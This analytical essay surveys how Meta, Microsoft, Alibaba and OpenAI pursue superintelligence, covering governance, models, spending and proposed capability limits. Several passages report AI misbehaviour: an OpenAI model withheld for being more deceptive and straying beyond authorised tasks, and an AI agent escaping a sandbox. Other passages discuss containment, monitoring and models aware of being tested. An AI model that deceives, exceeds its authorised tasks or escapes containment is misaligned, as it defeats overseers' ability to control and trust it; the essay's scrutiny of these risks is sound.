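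This also weakens the board's new powers. Zuckerberg describes Meta as "founder-controlled" in Meta's letter and says that nobody, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. But his votes elect the directors. The arrangement still provides some check, because outside directors can embarrass a chief executive by refusing to approve a release or by resigning.

The procedure Zuckerberg describes also applies only to releases, so a model that Meta used only internally, for example to improve its successors, would never come before the board. In the same letter, he writes that the most dangerous course for the balance of power would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

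### The Muse models

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after its founding. The model placed in the top five on tests by Artificial Analysis. That was a quick recovery from Llama 4, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still had the strongest public models late in the year.

Meta also changed its policy with Muse Spark by not releasing the model's weights. Zuckerberg had long promoted open models, but in his 2025 letter he warned that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it opened. Since then it has kept its flagship closed and opened lesser models. Muse Glimmer, released on the day of the August 2026 letter, has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. The larger open model followed in October, just before Beam. Keeping its best model closed seems at odds with Meta's view that concentrated power is the main danger.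 Meta argues that people can have access to a superintelligence without owning a copy, but the company could withdraw or change that access at any time.

The clearest commercial success so far is the Muse agent, which Meta launched in September. On 21 October Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). This is less than 3 per cent of the two countries' population, and he was counting accounts, not continuing users. Still, few AI products have grown so fast, and Meta can promote this one to the billions of people who use its other apps.

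Meta says it held the agent back for several months to make it safe. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the proposal. Zuckerberg did not support it, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that each company had the responsibility, incentive and ability to go at a safe pace by itself, and wrote of Meta's delay, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

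### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Wang posted an essay on X called *Superintelligence is Arriving*. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang took the proof as a sign that intelligence was no longer the main obstacle. He wrote that what remained was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research.

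He then said he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He criticised colleagues in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

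The inference from the Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the warning. A proof can be scored clearly, unlike much of what people would want from a superintelligence, and "experimentation" is a large remaining obstacle. The worry about control does not depend on this inference and would be just as serious if the systems took ten years to arrive.

Some accounts have since credited Wang or Meta with supporting an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, apparently by mistake. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, notes that the essay does not call for a halt and that members of Congress used it to argue for a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a co-sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, shared the essay within hours. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and freeze work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new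 federal department had written safety rules. In a milder follow-up, Wang said that Meta was investing more in safety every day and repeated Zuckerberg's call for all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve people.

Wang published the essay on his personal account, and he can't commit Meta to anything that Zuckerberg opposes. Meta's position is in the August letter, which includes plans for some recursive self-improvement. The essay is better read as a very senior employee's opinion, which Meta has not adopted in full.

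### An AI chief who fears what his division is building

Much of the essay is compatible with Meta's aim. Wang objects to self-improvement that is "fully unconstrained", and Meta can reply that it would set limits and monitor the system's objectives. He wants technology that gives people more "agency and empowerment", which is almost a summary of personal superintelligence. An agent that knows its user well and follows instructions does not have to be a thousand times cleverer than everyone in every field.

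The word "superintelligence" in the division's name is harder to explain away. It means a system far beyond people, and Wang does not say how far beyond them a system could go before they lost control of it. If a thousandfold advantage is too much, a tenfold one may be safe, but neither Wang nor Zuckerberg has proposed a limit or a way to measure one. OpenAI's leaders did so eight days later. Zuckerberg's remedy of giving everyone a superintelligence doesn't help much either, because a billion agents that nobody can control may check one another without leaving people in charge of any of them.

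Wang and Zuckerberg also differ on whether superintelligence is inevitable. Wang calls it lazy thinking to assume so. But Zuckerberg's reason for pursuing self-improvement is that any company that abstains will "inherently fall behind", which treats the race as a fact that Meta can only adapt to. If he is right about the incentive, no company can escape it by holding back alone, and the obvious way out is an agreement or a law that binds them all. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. His own proposal, that every company give most of its computing power to serving people, would also need coordination, and it has no inspectors and no agreed way of counting. Meta could count a training run for the next Muse model as serving people or not, even if the current Muse had designed the experiments.

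## Microsoft and Alibaba: superintelligence as the aim of a cloud company

Like Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba can pay for AI research out of the profits of an existing business. Both also rent computing power to other companies through large cloud divisions, which Meta does not have. Microsoft's is Azure, and Alibaba, a Chinese company best known for online shopping, has Alibaba Cloud. A cloud company earns more when its customers use more AI, even if somebody else made the model. Both companies therefore have a reason to predict very powerful AI whether or not they expect to build it.

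### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft's project began on 6 November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman published the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 and runs its AI division, Microsoft AI. In the essay he announced a superintelligence team that he would lead. Its goal is "humanist superintelligence", by which he means very advanced AI that works on particular problems, within limits, and stays subordinate to people. He rules out an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" and any system designed to beat all humans at all tasks. He gives three examples: a companion for everyone who wants one, a "medical superintelligence" within a few years, and AI that helps make clean energy cheap and abundant before 2040.

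Suleyman's reason for the limits is close to MIRI's argument. He argues that a system that keeps improving has to be both contained (secured and controlled) and aligned (made to care enough about people not to harm them). Its makers can never finish either job because the system keeps changing, and every other developer has to do the same. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. MIRI concludes that nobody should build such a system, whereas Suleyman concludes that Microsoft should build a series of specialised ones, which he expects to be easier to control. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

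Humanist superintelligence does not meet Suleyman's own definition of superintelligence. He describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond that, but says his team is aiming at something narrower. Like Harmonic's mathematical superintelligence, it is also too narrow to meet Bostrom's definition. Microsoft still has a better claim to the word than Harmonic, because enough specialised systems could eventually cover nearly every field. However, the safety argument for specialised systems gets weaker as they cover more fields, because a hundred of them passing work to one another may be as hard to control as one general system.

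Fletcher and Khan object that a goal that seems close but hasn't been reached is convenient for marketing. A company can present each small improvement as a step towards superintelligence and put off questions about who is liable when the product does harm. Suleyman admits that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster. He proposes that companies and governments coordinate in response, but his essay doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular limit.

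### The diagnosis study

Suleyman's main evidence that specialised superintelligence is possible is a medical study Microsoft had published that June. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a system the researchers tested on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They turned each case into a step-by-step exercise in which the system started with a short description of the patient, asked questions, ordered tests that each had a price, and gave a diagnosis when it was ready.

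MAI-DxO got up to 85 per cent of the cases right, while 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20 per cent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* gives the system's score as 80 per cent. The system's two scores come from different settings, and the setting for the higher score put accuracy ahead of the cost of tests.

The main criticism is that the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, which they might use in real life. The journal also picks unusual and instructive cases, and many doctors would refer such patients to a specialist. The 20 per cent figure therefore measures what doctors can do from memory on some of the hardest cases in medicine. Suleyman goes further than the study when he writes in his essay that human doctors "max out at about 20%", which treats the average of one group as a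 limit on the whole profession.

The system might still do better in a fairer comparison, since the doctors would have to do more than four times as well to match it. A fairer comparison would include specialists with their usual resources, and ordinary patients. Most people with a headache don't have a rare disease, and a system good at finding rare diseases could order many unnecessary tests for them.

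The study also gives little support to the idea that Microsoft can build superhuman medical AI without building general AI first, because MAI-DxO relies on general-purpose models. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it combines several models, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which can also write software and essays. MAI-DxO restricts what these models do, but their underlying abilities are still just as broad.

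### Permission to pursue AGI

Microsoft could not have announced such a team much earlier. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company's deal with OpenAI clearly limited what Suleyman could do when he arrived. The two companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, nine days before the essay. Microsoft (2025) says the agreement allows it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI has declared AGI, the agreement limits the computing power behind its models, but that limit is well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

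Microsoft could sell AI products and cloud services without building its own superintelligence. Its agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that come after AGI, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI.

The companies loosened the arrangement again in April 2026. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's share of revenue also no longer depends on whether OpenAI reaches AGI. Under the October agreement, the companies would share revenue until an expert panel confirmed that it had. Microsoft now receives its share through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total.

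### From superintelligence to self-sufficiency

In March 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, merged the consumer and business teams that make Copilot, its AI assistant, and put Jacob Andreou in charge of the product. This left Suleyman free to concentrate on superintelligence. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, which contains memos from both men, Suleyman explains the change partly by saying that he came to Microsoft with "an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". Both men also cite their wish for models that improve Microsoft's products and reduce the cost of running AI for its customers, which Suleyman promises to deliver over the next five years.

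The Decoder points out that Nadella had once called AI models a commodity. Microsoft could still have reason to build its own, since a company that buys large quantities of a commodity may well decide to make it if that is cheaper.

By August 2026 Ali Farhadi, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, was leading the superintelligence team, while Suleyman remained chief executive of Microsoft AI. In *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Farhadi described the long-term mission as self-sufficiency. This goal is much easier to check than humanist superintelligence, since Microsoft will have reached it when its products no longer need anyone else's models. A company with no interest in superintelligence could also have this goal.

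### Microsoft's models

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced seven models, including MAI-Thinking-1, the team's first reasoning model. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them at a time. According to the technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the team trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, without distillation, or training it to imitate other companies' models. Distillation is quick, but Microsoft argues that it produces models that are harder to steer and adapt less well to new situations.

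MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics exam for school pupils, and 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred its answers to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.8 per cent on the same AIME. The difference is less than one of the exam's 30 questions, so the test can hardly separate good models any more. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Microsoft's model trailed rivals on graduate-level science and agentic programming.

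Microsoft calls the process behind the model a "hill-climbing machine". The term refers to an organisation of people who keep testing changes and adopting the ones that work, not to recursive self-improvement. The method resembles Reflection's ladder of small models, but Microsoft measures gains in training time as well as in calculations. Time is the more important measure for a company that rents out chips by the hour. In one test, a different arrangement of the model's experts was 3 per cent more efficient than the existing design when measured by calculations, but only 0.82 times as efficient when measured by time, because it used the chips less well. The team kept the existing design.

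The "humanist" part of the goal shows up in how the team trained the model to respond to requests. The team penalised harmful answers and needless refusals according to how much harm each could do. This is a sensible way to train an assistant, but it does not address the problem in Suleyman's essay of how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter than its makers.

On 15 October 2026 Microsoft announced a larger base model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Suleyman told employees that it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which cites Business Insider. If so, Microsoft has become very efficient at the first stage of training. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because it relied on confidential information about OpenAI's models. It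 measured how well each model predicts patterns in data, which is only part of what makes a finished product good. GPT-5.6 was also no longer OpenAI's best model.

Microsoft released seven more models on 17 November and advertised them mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 has 98 per cent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price. Customers may find that a very good offer, but the model is still slightly worse than its rival. A team whose main aim was to go far beyond human ability would probably advertise what its models can do that others can't.

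### Alibaba's three stages

Eddie Wu runs both Alibaba and its cloud division. On 24 September 2025 he used his speech at the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou to argue that AI would not stop at AGI. ChinaTalk (2025) called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted artificial superintelligence, in an industry that usually talks about AI in cautious and practical terms. Wu said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and described three stages on the way to superintelligence:

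1. **Emergence of intelligence.** Models acquire general abilities by learning from what people have written.
2. **Autonomous action.** AI uses tools and carries out tasks for people.
3. **Self-iteration.** AI improves itself and surpasses people.

According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu says AGI would free people from 80 per cent of their routine work, and superintelligence would produce "super scientists" and "super engineers". The first two of his stages describe things AI companies already do, and the third depends on the disputed step in Good's argument. The stages changed slightly within weeks. Zhang (2025), reporting on a speech Wu gave that November, lists them as emergence, AGI and superintelligence, with AGI replacing autonomous action. Neither version gives a test for when one stage ends and the next begins.

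Alibaba's spending plans are more definite. It had already committed 380 billion yuan to AI infrastructure over three years, which TechNode (2025) converts to $52 billion and Zhang (2025) to $53 billion. At the conference Wu promised to spend more than that but did not set a new total. The original commitment averages about $17.5 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what Meta expects to spend in 2026.

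Wu also said that by 2032 Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022, which is growth of about 26 per cent a year. In the same speech, he said that the number of tokens people process with AI was doubling every two to three months, which would multiply it by between 16 and 64 in a year. More efficient chips and models can close part of the gap between energy growth and token growth, but not for long if token use keeps growing at that rate. Alibaba's energy target looks like the plan of a company that expects strong growth in an ordinary business.

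Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, is part of the cloud division's strategy. Wu heads both the division and the whole group, so he sets the aim, the budget and the priorities of the people who build the models. He wants Qwen to be the "Android of the AI era". Google gives away Android, its phone operating system, and makes money from the services people use on it. Alibaba similarly gives away Qwen models and hopes that companies will rent its computers to run them. Forrester, a market research firm, judged that superintelligence might be distant but that Alibaba's approach to the cloud was practical.

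Alibaba gives models away, but it did not lead even among open models in the autumn of 2026. The leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese developer. Being behind matters less to Alibaba than it would to a company that sold only models, because customers can also run a competitor's open model on Alibaba's computers.

### Does a cloud company need to believe it?

Cloud companies will be able to charge for the enormous amounts of computing power that superintelligence would need, but they will also be able to rent out computers if AI becomes just a useful office tool. They lose heavily only if demand falls so far that their new data centres stand empty. Investing in these data centres is therefore a bet that demand for AI will grow, which could happen with or without superintelligence.

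Talking about superintelligence can also increase demand before anyone has built it. Customers who expect AI to improve quickly may sign longer contracts, and shareholders may accept more spending. Wu predicted that only five or six global cloud platforms would survive, which gives customers a good reason to choose a large one now.

The companies' spending is therefore weak evidence that they believe in their stated aim. Suppose a company that expects superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of building such data centres, and one that only expects AI to sell well has an 80 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 53 per cent confident that the company expects superintelligence after seeing construction start. The numbers are invented, but any two that are close together give a similar result.

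There are also reasons to think the two companies sincerely want to build superintelligence. A company with that aim would need data centres, and renting out spare capacity would be a sensible way to pay for them. Wu could have sold cloud services without mentioning superintelligence, as other Chinese companies did. Microsoft is paying to train its own models, although it could have relied on OpenAI's until 2032. It may want cheaper products and more bargaining power with OpenAI, but those motives don't rule out a sincere interest in superintelligence.

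Better evidence would come from choices that cost a cloud company money. When chips are scarce, Azure can't rent out the ones that Microsoft's superintelligence team uses for research, so the team's share of computing power would show how much the company is willing to give up for the aim. For Alibaba, the revealing choice would come at Wu's third stage. If the company expected Qwen to start improving itself, it would need to decide beforehand whether to keep giving the model away, because it couldn't take back copies that people had already downloaded.

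## OpenAI: a foundation, a company and a published research timetable

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. It is now a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a foundation appoints its board. In 2023 its leaders promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence, the kind of expensive commitment that shows how much a company cares about a stated aim. The promise failed within a year. In 2025 they set dates for an AI research assistant and an automated researcher, and OpenAI says it has met the first date.

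### How the aim moved

OpenAI's 2018 charter is about AGI and does not mention superintelligence. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is careful, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would reach AGI within two years. OpenAI decides whether a project meets these conditions.

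Superintelligence became a regular subject for OpenAI in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post about how to govern it, in which they said AI could exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They wrote that such systems would have "power beyond any technology yet created" and that the public should democratically set limits on them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They still wanted to build superintelligence, partly because they thought stopping everyone else would require something like a global surveillance regime.

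In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI as people had usually understood it, and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". This is the clearest statement of the aim by anyone at the company. OpenAI's policy proposals, as quoted in an article on europe.pub, have since described AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Read as a definition of superintelligence, this is stricter than it looks, because a person who can use the system should be able, by accepting its answers, to do at least as well as the system alone. The AI outperforms the person and AI together only when the person's changes make the answers worse.

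OpenAI's leaders have sounded more cautious about superintelligence in 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described the mission as making sure that AGI benefits everyone, and mentioned superintelligence mainly as something a handful of companies might use to hold power. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

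By 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman had written, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. In 2023 they had treated superintelligence as close to unstoppable. They still expect to build it, and the same piece calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

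### From charity to foundation

OpenAI's legal form has changed twice.

1. **A nonprofit, 2015.** The founders feared that AGI might slip out of human control. They thought a nonprofit would be a more trustworthy builder than Google, which then led the field, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The nonprofit had no shareholders.
2. **A capped-profit company, 2019.** Donations could not pay for enough computing power, so the nonprofit set up a company that could take investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.
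3. **A foundation and a public benefit corporation, October 2025.** The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group, which has ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The third step was the most disputed. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed that the nonprofit give up control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of the plan, argued that this would break the terms on which the charity existed. The charity's articles of incorporation commit it to making AGI benefit humanity and rule out private gain, so building AGI is only a means to that purpose. The letter quotes Altman saying in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California,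 where it has its headquarters.

Ending the cap still changed who would gain from superintelligence. If OpenAI builds a machine that can do most of the world's work, shareholders will keep the profit, most of which would have gone to the foundation under the cap. The foundation does have the right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI becomes only a very successful company, the foundation may do better with shares than under the cap, because few investors would have reached their limit.

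| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Estimated share after the 2026 funding round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% |
| Microsoft | About 27% | 23% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 40% |
| Buyers in the 2026 round | – | 14% |

The last column is approximate because it is based on the assumption that existing holders bought nothing in the round and that OpenAI issued no other shares. The foundation's power over the board comes from a separate right to appoint directors, so that power does not shrink when the foundation's holding does.

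### What the foundation can block

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring provided that OpenAI met several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation keeps a safety and security committee that can order the company to reduce a risk and can stop a release even if the company's own rules would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings but may not join that board. OpenAI must also tell Delaware's attorney general before making major changes to its governance.

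On paper, these powers are considerable, and much stronger than those of Meta's directors, whom Zuckerberg's votes elect. One weakness is that the same people fill most of the seats on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. When the new structure began, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation also has a financial reason to let the company grow, since nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

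The old nonprofit board had similar power and used it in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not keep the company together afterwards. If the foundation tried the same today, it would face more investors, with far more money at stake.

Stopping one product would be easier than dismissing a chief executive. OpenAI's managers stopped one themselves in September 2026, when they shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode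 is good evidence that safety tests can delay a valuable product, but it does not show that the foundation could impose such a delay on managers who opposed it.

As at Meta, power over releases does not cover a model that stays inside the company. The committee can demand other safeguards, but the attorneys general did not specify what it should do about such a model.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he gave his money. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case continued, and the restructuring went ahead that October.

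### Revenue and commitments

OpenAI had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025. By March 2026 it was earning about $2 billion a month, mostly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models. That month it closed a funding round of $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Amazon committed $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on conditions. Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, and SoftBank borrowed heavily to invest. Including this round, $13 billion from Microsoft, $6.6 billion raised in 2024 and $40 billion raised in 2025, investors have promised the company roughly $180 billion.

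Its planned spending on computing is much larger. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That is about seven times its annualised revenue in March 2026, and it excludes staff costs. In February 2026 the company gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion by 2030, according to CNBC. The two totals cover different periods, and neither is fixed, because suppliers can renegotiate or extend contracts of this kind. Even $600 billion over five years averages $120 billion a year, which would use up the entire 2026 funding round in about 12 months.

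Altman admits that buying so much computing power "while our revenue is relatively small" looks strange, and he attributes it to a belief in universal prosperity. The commercial reason is that he expects revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Going from $24 billion a year to $200 billion in four years would require growth of about 70 per cent a year. OpenAI has grown faster than that so far, though from a much smaller base. It could also raise money by selling shares to the public, but Altman said in September that he had no timetable for this (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

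This gap affects OpenAI's mission as well as its finances. A company that owes more than it earns has to keep investors confident and keep selling better models, so pausing for a year would cost OpenAI far more than it would cost a charity with ten researchers.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of making a superintelligence do what people intend. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use a great deal of computing power to run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years.

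The promise was smaller than many people assumed because it covered only computing "secured by that date". OpenAI says it ran about 0.2 gigawatts of computing in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the promise covered only the capacity running in 2023, a fifth of that was about 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 2025 capacity.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Axios. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised share of computing power. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that they took their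 role seriously, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

OpenAI has not published figures showing that alignment work in its other teams received the promised computing power, so the best available evidence is the testimony of the people who were supposed to receive it. OpenAI could argue that the promise applied to alignment research in general, not only to the original team, and that this research continued in other teams. The original deadline for solving the problem is July 2027.

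Part of the team's plan has continued without the team. OpenAI now wants to automate AI research in general, and its leaders argue that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. In 2023 alignment had its own team and budget. Under the current plan, the same automated researcher would work on both alignment and making models more capable, and managers would decide how to divide its time.

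### The research intern

On 28 October 2025, the day of the restructuring, Altman announced the two research targets. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target, and Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says its own measurements show that its systems meet this standard. Its researchers use AI agents throughout the day, often several at once, and now write code faster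 and run more experiments. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

This is a reasonable definition, and the claim is believable. The standard is not especially low, since many human interns couldn't do work that takes a skilled researcher several days. But OpenAI wrote the definition, made the measurements and announced the success. Altman's forecast contained no test, so a weaker system might also have earned the title. The evidence is also mainly about activity, and a laboratory that runs twice as many experiments does not necessarily make twice as many discoveries. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has other bottlenecks.

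Most early coverage repeated the announcement without testing it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, attributed the claim to the company and noted its next target, set for March 2028. The timing was awkward because, as Ammon News pointed out, OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misaligned AI the day before.

One outside analysis offers limited evidence on whether OpenAI's research has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that the models' errors in predicting text had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and the start of 2026. This could be because AI was helping OpenAI find better methods or simply because OpenAI had more chips, and the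 faster rate rests on less than a year of data.

The 2028 target will be harder to judge because OpenAI has worded it in different ways. The phrase "a legitimate AI researcher" suggests a system that can choose a question, investigate it and recognise a wrong answer. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems "may" do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by then, working with its staff. The company could probably announce success well before 2028 if that means a fraction of the code, but the target is far more ambitious if it means choosing which ideas to pursue. OpenAI could settle what the target means now by publishing a set of open research questions and letting outsiders judge the system's answers alongside its own researchers' answers.

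### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI began asking for the AI race to slow down. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) had reported this by 9 September in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Altman also supported Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

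Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November has two principles. The first is that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence can be relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

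The argument for a shared limit is that without one, careful companies fall behind careless ones. OpenAI says its own caution set it back in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that did not. Until they do, they are only proposing negotiations, and there is no limit for a company to break.

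### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". The idea comes from Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published eight days earlier.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers record the probability it assigned to the actual next token.

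loss = the average of –ln(probability given to the actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens in a row, its average loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

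Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text in pre-training, and that later training mainly harnesses what is already there. Understanding a proof or a program helps a model predict the proof's last line or the program's output. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's own code, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting powerful new abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural. Pachocki also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and more often aware that they are being tested.

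He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as developing a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

Companies can't compare their raw perplexity scores, because they divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on raw scores would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments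 were easy. The companies would still need to agree on the test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

OpenAI's own curve may also be less reliable than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

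A more basic problem is that Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but perplexity has no useful human reference point. Language models already predict the next token better than people do, even models that are plainly worse than people at most jobs. A company could use a perplexity limit to decide when to stop and check its safeguards, but nobody could use it to work out whether the model was twice as capable as a person or a thousand times.

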